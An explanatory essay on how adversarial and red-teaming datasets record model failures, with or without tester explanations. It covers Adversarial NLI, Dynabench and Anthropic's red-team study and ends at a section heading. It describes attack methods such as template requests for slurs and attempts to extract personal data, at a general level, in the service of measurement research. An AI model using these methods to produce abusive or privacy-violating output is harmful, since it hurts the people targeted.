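# Collecting adversarial examples with explanations or recording only whether attacks succeed

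## What is recorded when someone fools a model

People test AI models by writing inputs that they expect a model to get wrong. They keep the inputs that worked, either as a warning about the model or as material for training the next one. Some testers record only a mark or score for whether the attack worked (a success-only record). Others also ask the person who wrote the input to explain the failure in words. For instance, in *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked writers why they thought the model had erred. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) instead had attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4.

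Explanations take time to write, and someone then has to judge their quality. Whether they are worth the effort depends on what is being explained and how the record will be used, two questions that are easily confused.

### Wrong labels and unwanted outputs

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open a second statement (the hypothesis). In an invented example, the premise is a line from a medicine leaflet, "Adults may take one tablet every six hours, and no more than three in a day." The hypothesis is "An adult may take four tablets in a day if they are six hours apart." The right label is contradiction. If the hypothesis allowed only two tablets six hours apart, the label would be entailment. If it were "The tablets taste of mint", the label would be neutral, because the premise leaves that open.

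Even this small task needs a convention about whether two sentences describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but otherwise both may be true. The leaflet pair likewise assumes that both lines are about the same tablets. The researchers mostly avoided this problem in their own collection of about 570,000 pairs by having workers write each hypothesis as another caption for the same photo, which the workers never saw. They also sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more people and accepted a label only if at least three of the five votes agreed. About 2% of those pairs got no label. These pairs matter when collecting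 adversarial examples, because a model cannot be plainly wrong about a pair if people cannot agree on its label.

In adversarial data collection, people write inputs against a live model until it errs, then keep those inputs as data. In the natural language inference (NLI) version, the writer gets a premise and a target label, composes a hypothesis that fits the label, sees the model's prediction at once, and tries again if the model was right. A writer who is careless or cheating may submit a hypothesis that does not fit the target label, and a model that classifies it correctly will then appear to have been fooled. Other people therefore have to check that each apparent model failure is real. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a web platform for this kind of work, includes this check in its definition of the task, which is to find examples that the model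 will misclassify but another person will not. Its measure, the validated model error rate, divides the number of errors that people have confirmed by the total number of examples collected, so failed attempts have to be kept too.

Red teaming, which has a different origin, means deliberately probing a model for harmful or forbidden behaviour, using people or other models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" played the Soviet Union, and then to computer security. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the practice as methodically probing a system as an adversary would, an idea that has lasted as the term moved from the military to computer security and then to AI. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, most of them run by companies, with the research literature,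 and found no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and no standard for what to report afterwards. One team may publish every conversation and another a handful of examples. The main reported result is often the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged to have worked under a stated rule.

### One failure, two records

Suppose a pharmacy uses an NLI model to check the sentences on its website against the leaflets in its boxes. A tester submits the leaflet pair, and the model returns "entailment". Two other people confirm that the label should be "contradiction". Here is that failure stored both ways.

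| Field | Success-only record | Record with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Adults may take one tablet every six hours, and no more than three in a day. | Adults may take one tablet every six hours, and no more than three in a day. |
| Hypothesis | An adult may take four tablets in a day if they are six hours apart. | An adult may take four tablets in a day if they are six hours apart. |
| Verified label | Contradiction | Contradiction |
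| Model's label | Entailment | Entailment |
| Attack worked? | Yes | Yes |
| Tester's note | (none) | Three a day is the limit, so four is too many however far apart they are. The model saw "six hours" in both sentences and looked no further. I copied the true half of the rule and put a wrong number next to it. A customer who trusts the page could take an overdose. |

A conscientious person might type a note like this into a box marked "explain". Its four sentences are about four different things, and any of them could be wrong without the others being wrong.

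"Three a day is the limit, so four is too many however far apart they are" is an answer explanation, a written account of why the correct answer is correct. Anyone can check it using only the premise and the hypothesis. It would still be true if the model had got the pair right, or if there were no model.

The sentence about "six hours" is an error explanation, a written account of why the model got the input wrong. Rereading the pair does not show whether this explanation is correct. The model may have relied on the shared phrase, but it may instead handle "no more than" badly, or lean towards entailment whenever a hypothesis contains an "if". The only evidence in the record is the failure that prompted the explanation, and that failure fits all three possibilities equally well. To choose among them, someone has to run the model again on altered inputs.

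An attack description is the attacker's statement of what they tried, as in "I copied the true half of the rule and put a wrong number next to it." The input confirms part of this, since it contains the spacing rule and the number is wrong. The rest concerns the tester's intentions, which people report less reliably than one might hope. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) cites classic work in psychology that found people's reports of their own mental processes highly inaccurate. Writing the description before the attack at least keeps the outcome from influencing it. If the tester adds that the trick is *why* the attack worked, that claim is an error explanation and needs the same testing.

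A harm explanation is a written account of why an output counts as harmful or breaks a rule. Checking it requires the output, the rule, and some knowledge of the world, but no theory of how the model works. In the overdose example, the checker needs to know what a fourth tablet does to an adult and who reads the page. The explanation also depends on where the model is used, since the same wrong label would hurt nobody in a classroom exercise. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one language model used both to help with creative writing and to summarise patient records, where the second use clearly carries the greater risk.

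### Asking for the right explanation

Research on explanations in language processing has mostly dealt with why an answer is correct. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, review 65 datasets of explanations that answer the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" The question doesn't specify who assigned the label. The people who wrote those explanations were justifying the true label, whereas a debugger wants to know why the model assigned the false one. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a related distinction that researchers draw when they grade highlighted words as explanations, between plausibility (how well the words support the label in human eyes) and faithfulness (how accurately they represent the model's own decision process). A tester who explains a model's error is trying to be faithful to a process that the tester cannot see, and can easily write an explanation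 that is only plausible.

People who can give an answer cannot always explain it. Tan borrows an example from psychology in which most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Everyday explanations also leave out steps, because nobody argues from axioms. Explanations can also depend on what annotators are asked. Tan compares two sentiment studies in which researchers wanted annotators to mark the words behind a judgement. One study asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, and the other asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment, so there is no reason to expect annotators to mark the same words in both.

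If there is only a single box marked "explain", writers are therefore likely to produce a mixture like the one in the table, which someone must later separate. Kiela and colleagues asked their NLI writers for two separate texts, one on why the example was correct and one on why the model might be wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's red team, use a scheme with separate entries for the techniques and steps of an attack, the weakness that made it possible, and its impact. These correspond roughly to the attack description, the error explanation and the harm explanation. The scheme has no entry for an answer explanation, which makes sense because a red team seldom has one correct answer to explain. The weakness entry is the least reliable of the three. In two of their published cases it reads, in substance, "insufficient safety training". That may well be true, but it is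 a claim about how developers trained the model, and a successful attack cannot establish it.

### Who decides that the attack worked

An attack on a classifier, a model that picks from a fixed list of labels, succeeds if the model's label differs from the verified label. People may disagree about the verified label, but once they have settled it, no one has to make a judgment about the model's output. Tasks where the model copies an answer out of a passage are nearly as simple, but they require someone to choose a threshold. For the question-answering data on Dynabench, the researchers measured the word overlap between the model's answer and the writer's, and counted the model as fooled when the two were different enough.

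If the pharmacy uses a chatbot instead of a classifier, it is harder to judge whether an attack worked, because there is no verified label to consult. A tester might ask whether four tablets a day is all right, and the chatbot might reply that the leaflet gives three as the limit but plenty of adults manage on four. The attack probably succeeded if the rule is that the chatbot must not encourage unsafe doses, but it failed if the rule is only that the chatbot must always state the limit. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2021 and suggested recasting such tasks as multiple choice, or asking the annotator whether the output was good enough.

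*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets the problem out formally. A judge J reads the prompt and the model's response, then returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain strings, or another model. The criterion s is the verdict that a perfect reading of the rule would give. The attack success rate is the average of J, but people want to know the average of s. Studies seldom write s down, and without it nobody can say how accurate the judge is.

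With a stated criterion the damage done by a bad judge becomes a matter of arithmetic. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. For one try per prompt, the expected rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which half of attacks truly succeed (α = 0.5), and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30) and mostly misses on the second (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16). The expected measured success rates are then 0.60 and 0.46, so the second system looks safer even though both are equally easy to attack.

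Chouldechova and colleagues point out that success rates in work on getting models to comply with forbidden requests usually count requests rather than individual attempts. An attacker may try each request many times and score it as a success if any try works. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. (They take the 392 from a published comparison of a rate of this kind with one that allowed a single try per request.) Researchers usually cannot correct for this later unless they logged the experiment in detail. A success-only record of a free-text attack should therefore also include the rule, the judge, the number of tries and the model's settings. A harm explanation is more useful here than it was for the classifier, because it lets a second reader see which rule the judge applied and disagree with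 the judgement.

### What the record is for

Supervised training needs an input and its correct label, and a success-only record of an NLI failure has both. For free text, recording only success is less useful because it identifies a reply to avoid without supplying a better one. Explanations can be used in training as an additional signal or as text that the model learns to produce alongside its answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović list both uses, along with a third, comparing a model's explanations with human ones. How long an explanation stays accurate depends on what it describes. The sentence about the three-tablet limit will be true for every future model, while the sentence about "six hours" concerns one model at one time and may be out of date after the next round of training.

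Measuring how often attacks succeed requires a consistent rule for judging success and a count of failed attempts as well as successful ones. A written account of a single model failure adds nothing to that count, though it may reveal that a judge has been misreading the rule. Not every exercise is meant to produce a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that much red teaming works as an existence proof, where one good example is enough to show that a bad behaviour can happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, because a benchmark covers harms that people have already described, while a red team may find new ones.

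Error explanations look most useful for diagnosis, where the aim is to learn what a failure has in common with others, but this is also where they are least reliable. Diagnosis is still possible with success-only records, since someone can read a few hundred of them later and sort them by type. That person would have to do without the tester's help what the tester might have done at the time.

The people who find a fault are often not the ones who fix it. At Microsoft the red team only identifies risks, and product teams build the mitigations, so the engineer fixing a fault may never have spoken to the person who found it. Knowing the suspected weakness could save that engineer days, or waste them if the suspicion is wrong. An explanation of the harm helps in deciding what to fix first. The engineer needs only the stored input and the rule for success to rerun the attack and check whether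 the fix worked on that input.

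## Datasets that asked writers why the model failed

Researchers were inviting attackers to explain their attacks some years before Adversarial NLI. In 2017, a workshop on language processing held a contest, adapted from one in computer security, in which some teams built systems and others tried to break them. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules and results. In the main task, systems had to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

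### Pairs of sentences with an optional rationale

The breakers first saw how the systems had labelled some sample sentences. They then took sentences from a set that the organisers supplied, changed each one slightly, and submitted the old and new versions together. A pair broke a system if the system labelled one version correctly and the other wrongly. The organisers gave the example of "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", since a simple system might take "mad" as a sign of a bad review. They wanted changes small enough that anyone could trace the failure to its cause. Two inputs form a contrast pair if they differ only in the feature that an explanation names as the cause. A reader can learn something about the failure from such a pair even if the breaker writes no explanation.

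The organisers encouraged breakers to add a rationale for each change but did not require one. In the sample that Ettinger and colleagues printed, two of the four teams gave none. Both had used programs to find or generate their changes, so they probably had little reasoning to write down. The other two teams' rationales are very short, such as "Comparative" and "Sarcasm (single cue)". These are attack descriptions, because they name the feature of language that the breaker changed. They become error explanations only if someone adds that the systems could not handle that feature.

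It is easy to infer too quickly why a model failed. One team took a sentence describing a film as "a little too willing" to indulge itself and changed the phrase to "just willing enough". The team labeled the original negative and the new version positive, but all six systems labeled both negative. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems could not infer the positive effect of "just … enough". But the sentence also calls the film "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive)", and a system that reacted only to those words would have given the same two answers. Ettinger and colleagues add that they would want several pairs aimed at the same feature before trusting such a conclusion.

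Rationales did not affect the scores. A team's score depended on the share of its pairs that broke each system, with more weight for breaking a system that was accurate on ordinary sentences. The two teams that gave rationales came first and second, with scores of about 31 and 29, against 19 and 7 for the other two. But those teams had also chosen their changes by linguistic strategy, while the other two relied on programs, so the result is not evidence that writing a rationale helps.

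The breakers supplied the labels. The organisers made crowd-sourced labels available so teams could look for large discrepancies, but the contest had no separate stage for validating labels. When the organisers read through the pairs afterwards, they found some labels questionable and some changes too large for the pair to isolate anything. They recommended that future contests have outsiders validate the labels, perhaps only for disputed examples to save time and money. They worried that bad labels would skew the scores. A bad label also makes a rationale useless, because there is then no failure to explain.

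### Showing writers what the model relied on

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) let writers watch the model react as they typed, which the breakers could not do. The screen showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had mattered most to its prediction. The writers were trivia enthusiasts who write for Quizbowl, an academic competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues, ordered from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers had to produce questions that people could answer but that a computer would answer late or wrongly.

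Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of model. One was a search engine that matched the words of the question against stored text, and its highlights simply marked the matches. The other was a neural network, which represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector). For this model they estimated the importance of word *i* as

importance(*i*) = (∂f / ∂vᵢ) · vᵢ,

where f is the model's prediction and vᵢ is the vector for the word. The formula approximates how much the prediction would change if the word were absent. A highlight is therefore evidence about what the model relied on, though only approximate evidence, and a writer looking at it is in a better position to explain an error than one who sees only the answer.

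One example of the process is a question about Johannes Brahms. The writer's first draft names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the pieces behind one of his works, and the system answers correctly almost at once. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so she or he replaces it with a description of Pohl as an archivist and adds that scholars disagree about who wrote the theme. The system now guesses Chopin. When the writer later mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", the system gets the answer right again, so the writer changes the title to the original German, and the system again answers incorrectly.

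The interface saved these edits, and Wallace and colleagues used the history to look for recurring failures. An edit history can partly replace a written explanation. Replacing the English title with the German one changes nothing else in the clue, so a reader can see what the failure depended on. The edit about Pohl is less informative because the author removed the name and added new material at the same time, and either change could have misled the system.

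The project collected 1,213 questions from 115 authors. Some of the questions didn't fool a model, because authors who gave up could submit their questions anyway. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 ordinary championship questions. The players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted earlier on the adversarial questions. Because only a sample was tested, the results are better evidence that the collection as a whole is fair than that any particular question is.

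Only some of the failures were specific to one model. In the first round, questions written against the search engine also hurt the neural models. The accuracy of a network that the writers had never seen fell from 54.1% on regular questions to 32.4% on theirs. In the second round, questions written against the neural network had hardly any effect on the search engine, although Wallace and colleagues had given both groups of writers the same kind of help. A writer who correctly explained why the neural network failed could still have been describing a fault that the search engine lacked, and no one could have known this from the question alone.

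### How Adversarial NLI collected its reasons

Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI in three rounds, using a live model, asking writers for a written reason, and checking the label. The writers were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had no special training in linguistics. Each saw a premise and a target label in plain wording: "definitely correct" for entailment, "definitely incorrect" for contradiction, and "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect" for neutral. After writing a hypothesis, the writer saw the model's probability for each of the three labels, but no highlighted words. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.

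When the model was wrong, the writer had to explain why they thought it had failed. Two other workers then judged the pair. If both agreed with the writer's label, the example counted as a confirmed error, and if they split, a third worker broke the tie. These verifiers could also overrule the writer and give the pair a different label. If they could not agree, Nie and colleagues discarded the example. Nie and colleagues paid writers a bonus for each confirmed error and raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

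The model changed from round to round. The first was BERT, a language model from 2018, trained on existing NLI data. For the second round, the researchers trained several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, on data that included the first round's examples, and for the third they added the second round's examples. The copies differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and the system picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. This made sense for the dataset but made the writers' reasons harder to interpret, because a writer who needed six tries might have formed a theory from the behaviour of several copies and then used it to explain a different copy's error.

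| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT | RoBERTa copies | RoBERTa copies | |
| Examples in the dataset | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 | 169,265 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 18.54% |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 9.52% |
| Share of apparent errors confirmed | 62% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| Median tries per premise | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
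| Median time per confirmed error | 125 s | 189 s | 157 s | 156 s |

Verification confirmed about half of the apparent successes. A team that only compared the model's label with the writer's would have reported a success rate of 18.54%, nearly twice the confirmed rate. The problem was worse in the later rounds. Confirmed errors fell from 18.33% of examples to 8.07% between the first two rounds, while unconfirmed errors fell only from about 11% to 8.5%. Better models make fewer real mistakes, but writers keep submitting pairs with doubtful labels at close to the old rate, so a larger share of the apparent successes will be false. Verification therefore matters more as models improve, whether or not anyone collects explanations.

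Writers gave their reasons before the verifiers saw the pair, so about half of the reasons concerned errors that nobody later confirmed. Applying the percentages to the whole dataset gives roughly 31,000 reasons, about 15,000 of them for unconfirmed errors. Asking for reasons only after verification would have avoided this wasted effort, but by then the writers would have moved on and might not have remembered what they had been thinking.

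The times in the table measure how long writers took to find an error. Nie and colleagues do not report separately how long writers took to give the reason for it, but length is a rough guide. In the development examples, which are used to check models before the final test, the average reason is 21 words long and the average hypothesis is 10. Writers therefore typed about twice as much to explain a successful attack as to write the hypothesis that succeeded, although they had usually typed several failed hypotheses first.

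The confirmed labels look sound. Nie and colleagues measured agreement among the writer and the first two verifiers using Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It was 0.72 in the first round, 0.69 in the second and 0.68 in the third, close to the 0.70 for the earlier corpus of photo captions by Bowman and colleagues. These figures overstate agreement in Adversarial NLI a little, because they cover only the development and test sets, which contain only confirmed errors and so exclude the worst disagreements. No comparable figure exists for the reasons, because the verifiers were judging labels.

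### What the writers explained

One premise in the second round defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The target label is contradiction, but the model answered "entailment". When asked why the model had gone wrong, the writer replied, "Melee weapons are good for hand to hand combat, but NOT ranged." This reply explains well why the label is contradiction, but it does not mention the model.

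A writer in the third round did answer the question. The premise is a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The premise entails this, but the model chose neutral. The writer gave an answer explanation and an error explanation in the same box. The first is that people who chant a name must think they know it. The second is a guess that the word "believe" may have made the statement look ambiguous to the model.

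The melee reply is the more typical of the two. The instructions asked writers to explain the model's mistake, but of the twelve examples Nie and colleagues print with reasons, only three include any such explanation. The other nine justify the label, in one case on the grounds that lampposts don't typically move. The researchers picked these examples for display, so the proportion is only suggestive, but a later audit makes clear that the wording of the complete development set shows the same tendency.

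The bonus may have contributed to this. It depended on whether other people accepted the label, so it gave writers a reason to argue for the label but no reason to think hard about the model. Writers also knew why the label was right, since they had built the hypothesis around it, but all they knew about the model was the three probabilities they saw after each try.

Even the answer explanations were not always reliable. In one pair, the premise places an Australian naval base in Port Melbourne, and the hypothesis claims that it was in Perth before it changed its name. Both verifiers agreed that this was a contradiction. The writer explained that a naval base cannot be moved, which is a shaky generalisation even if the label is right, and nothing in the procedure would have caught the flawed explanation.

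Other reasons are useful because they show what the label depends on. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders* as a 2004 horror film and a remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, and the verified label is entailment. The writer's reason states the assumption that the year is 2019. By 2026 neither age is right. A dataset that recorded only success would still count models wrong for rejecting the hypothesis, and anyone puzzled by the pair would have to work out the missing date.

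In another pair, Greg gives a survey all the information that he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The verified label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. The writer's explanation was that the model could not tell a significant difference between "some" and "all". The model's answer is defensible, though, because in strict logic anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. The pair is a contradiction only because "some" usually suggests "not all" in conversation. The model may have failed to apply that convention, or its training data may have used the stricter reading. The writer's explanation is useful mainly because it draws attention to a label that people might dispute.

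### Why an expert had to tag the examples again

The 3,200 free-text reasons do not show which kinds of example are hard for a model. To find out, Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020, revised 2022), had an expert tag every pair in the development set with the types of inference it involved. The scheme has 40 tags under a few broad headings, such as numerical inference, reference (working out who or what a phrase refers to), and "tricky" inference, which covers wordplay, word order and what a speaker implies without stating it. The expert had a decade's training in linguistics and needed several hundred hours, or roughly five to ten minutes a pair.

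The writers' reasons could not replace this tagging. A typical reason is specific to its example, such as that Bernardo Provenzano was only suspected of leading a Mafia faction. To count it alongside similar cases, someone has to recognise that the example turns on negation and on what "suspected" implies. Williams and colleagues applied a tag only if they thought a person would need that type of inference to reach the label, so they did not tag a pair as numerical just because its text contained a number. They considered this judgement too difficult to automate or to give to untrained workers.

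Because of that condition, the tags are explanations of the correct answer in a standard form. They describe what a person has to do to get the pair right, not how the model got it wrong. Williams and colleagues later ran eight models on the tagged pairs and compared how much probability each assigned to the correct label for each type. This diagnoses the models' failures more dependably than asking the person who wrote the pair, because it uses hundreds of examples of each main type and anyone can repeat it with a new model.

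The analysis has to be repeated for new models because the results change with the model. The 2020 version names reference as the hardest heading, while the 2022 version, which used stronger models, names tricky inference as the hardest for all of them. The printed figures support the 2022 claim only for the best model, ALBERT-XXLarge, which gave the correct label an average probability of 0.56 on tricky pairs and 0.61 on pairs involving reference. Three of the other four newly trained models did slightly worse on reference than on tricky inference. All of these models are long out of date. The best one got 63% of the development set right, and Williams and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no model had yet passed 70%. The tags can still be used with any later model, except on the few pairs, such as the one about *Toolbox Murders*, whose labels are no longer correct.

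Changes in the tag counts across rounds are harder to interpret because the source texts changed in the third round. Numerical pairs made up 40.8% of the development set in the first round, 38.5% in the second and 20.3% in the third. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, which is full of dates, while the third added fiction, news and instructions. About 40% of the Wikipedia pairs were numerical, against 3.5% of the fiction pairs. The drop in the third round therefore doesn't show that the models had learned to handle numbers or that writers had moved on to other weaknesses. The fair comparison is between the first two rounds, where the share fell by only 2.3 points.

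### How far two experts agreed

One person did the tagging, so Williams and colleagues had a second expert repeat part of it. In the 2020 version of the paper, the two experts agreed 92% of the time on the broad headings and 75% on the detailed tags, based on 200 pairs. The 2022 version, based on 300 pairs and about 35 hours of the second expert's work, reverses the order, with 72% agreement on the headings and 91% on the detailed tags. The 2022 figures are preferable because that version supports them with results for every tag.

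The 91% is less impressive than it looks. Williams and colleagues count two experts as agreeing if both used a tag or if neither did, and they put chance agreement at 50%. That would be right only if each expert used a tag on half of the pairs. Most of the detailed tags are rare, so two people who scattered them at random would still agree nearly all the time, simply by leaving the same pairs untagged. The counts for each expert make it possible to estimate chance agreement properly:

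| Tag | Uses by first expert | Uses by second expert | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 94 | 112 | 88.6% | 55% |
| Negation | 34 | 33 | 94.3% | 80% |
| Reasoning from outside knowledge | 176 | 226 | 59.1% | 54% |
| Presupposition | 19 | 66 | 74.9% | 74% |

The experts clearly agreed on when a pair depended on numbers or negation. On presupposition, where a sentence takes something for granted without stating it, they agreed no more than chance. They agreed only a little more on reasoning from outside knowledge, the most common category in the dataset. These were trained linguists who had practised together and discussed their differences, and they were explaining only why an answer is correct. It would be surprising if untrained writers, with far less information, did better at explaining why a model was wrong.

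### The wording of the reasons

Williams and colleagues counted the words in the reasons but did not grade the reasons themselves. The reasons use a narrower vocabulary than the premises or the hypotheses. "System" is the second most common word, after "not", probably because the job was advertised as "Beat the System". The reasons also contain many verbs for mental states, such as "think", "know" and "confused", and many hedges, such as "probably", "may" and "could". Williams and colleagues suggest that the writers may have been treating the model as if it had a mind, at least as a figure of speech, and that they hedged because they were somewhat aware that a human guess about a model could be wrong.

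Many of the words counted probably express doubt about the facts in the premise rather than anything about the model. "Know" occurs 343 times, and 263 of those are in reasons for neutral pairs. (The paper prints the same counts for entailment, evidently by mistake, since the rows would then add up to more than the total.) Neutral pairs also account for 133 of the 221 uses of "may" and 119 of the 181 uses of "could". A writer justifying a neutral label would naturally say that we do not know, as one did about whether an Indian politician's brother was also a politician.

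The same goes for "correct" and "incorrect", which Williams and colleagues take as references to the model's performance. The interface used "definitely correct" and "definitely incorrect" as label names, and "definitely" is also among the most common words in the reasons. One writer begins by saying that the hypothesis is "not definitely correct nor definitely incorrect", which repeats the target label.

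The best available estimate of how many writers tried to explain the error comes from counting the word "system". It occurs 753 times in 3,200 reasons, so no more than about a quarter of them can contain that exact word. Some writers used "AI" or "model" instead, but too rarely to change the estimate much. The rate for "system" also fell, from 331 uses per thousand reasons in the first round to 198 in the second and about 187 in the third. Writers may have found the stronger models harder to understand, or they may have tired of guessing. Anyone who wants explanations of the model's errors from Adversarial NLI has to search for them among a larger number of explanations of the answer.

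Kiela and colleagues dealt with this part of the problem on Dynabench by asking writers to explain separately why the correct answer was right and why the model got it wrong. The melee writer's sentence would have gone in the first field, and readers would have seen that the second was empty.

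## Red teaming that records whether the attack succeeded

In Adversarial NLI, writers attacked a model that could only choose among three labels, and other people checked each apparent error. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead had people attack chatbots and judge their own success.

### How Anthropic collected its attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks, each a conversation with an AI assistant. Their task was to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and they decided for themselves what counted as harmful. After each message, the worker saw two replies from the same model and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The ratings clustered at both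 ends of the scale, and the workers judged about 35% of attacks successful.

Showing the attacker two replies per turn gave them two chances to get a bad one. It also produced pairs of replies in which a person had marked one as worse. Ganguli and colleagues used these pairs to train a preference model, which gives more harmful replies lower scores. They then scored every reply and used the lowest score in each conversation as a second measure of how well the attack had worked.

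A success-only record doesn't include a better reply, but the worker's choice between two replies partly makes up for this by identifying the less harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues built two defences on the preference model, which learned from workers' choices without written explanations of why a reply was harmful. In rejection sampling, the system generates 16 replies and shows only the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every model size, although often because the system gave evasive answers.

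The labor was also cheap. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.54 an attack. The 307 workers from Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The other 17 came from the freelance site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Engineering and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold.

Besides whether each attack succeeded, the record includes a short description of the planned attack, which the worker typed before the conversation. Ganguli and colleagues asked for it mainly to encourage creative attacks that kept to one topic. They report using it only as a control variable. They ran the preference model on the descriptions to estimate how harmful each worker's intention was, and found that differences in intention did not explain their main results. Even this use was questionable, because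 the preference model had been trained on chatbots' replies, not people's plans. The published dataset includes the descriptions, so others can still compare what attackers planned with what they did.

The two measures of success led to different conclusions about model size. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend in how hard models were to attack as they grew, whatever the defence. RLHF models did become harder to attack as they grew when success was measured by the preference model's scores. This is the study's headline finding, but RLHF had trained those models to do well on the same kind of score, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the improvement may therefore be in scoring well with the preference model.

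### Template attacks

Mechanical Turk workers earned more by finishing more sets, regardless of the quality of their attacks. Some wrote a template asking for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for some group, then submitted it repeatedly with a new group or letter. Each submission went into the dataset as a separate attack with its own rating. The total of 38,961 attacks therefore overstates their variety, and a success rate computed from it gives extra weight to the templated attacks. About 50 workers supplied roughly 80% of the attacks, so the habits of a few people could affect the results considerably.

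Asking for a description of the plan did not prevent this, probably because a plan is as easy to copy as a prompt. Nie and colleagues paid for confirmed successes when they collected Adversarial NLI. Doing the same here would discourage lazy attacks that fail, but it would reward reusing a template that works even more than paying by the set does.

### How far people agreed that an attack had worked

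To check the ratings, Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on a prompted model and 500 on an RLHF model, both of the largest size. Three reviewers read each transcript and rated its success on the same scale from 0 to 4. Fleiss's kappa measures their agreement as

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and Pₑ is the share who would agree if everyone gave out marks at random, at the overall rate for each mark.

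Suppose three reviewers mark ten transcripts as success or failure. They all mark two as successes and five as failures. They split on the other three, with two votes for success on one transcript and one on each of the other two. All three pairs of reviewers agree on each unanimous transcript, but only one pair in three agrees on each split one. The observed agreement, P, is therefore (7 × 1 + 3 × ⅓) / 10, or 0.80. Ten of the thirty marks are "success", so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is (⅓)² + (⅔)², or about 0.56. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. It is well below the 80% observed agreement because more than half of that agreement would be expected by chance.

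That 0.55 is also the highest figure Ganguli and colleagues obtained. Kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they treated ratings of 3 and 4 as success and lower ratings as failure. Part of that rise is expected, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as no less a disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. The figure was about 0.7 for the labels in Adversarial NLI, whose writers had definitions to work from.

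For the remaining 38,000 or so attacks, the only human rating is the attacker's own, which is the one that lowered agreement in the sample. Re-rating everything would have been expensive and would have exposed more people to unpleasant text. (Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it.)

Raters can disagree about success even when they interpret the same words the same way. In 916 of the attacks, workers tried to get personal information out of the model, and some of the addresses it gave turned out not to exist. One rater might call that a success because the model was willing to give out an address, while another might call it a failure because nobody's privacy was harmed. A number from 0 to 4 can't show which view the rater took. Other attacks asked for dangerous technical information, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure their workers had the expertise to judge whether the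 answers were useful.

### Wrong marks where there is a right answer

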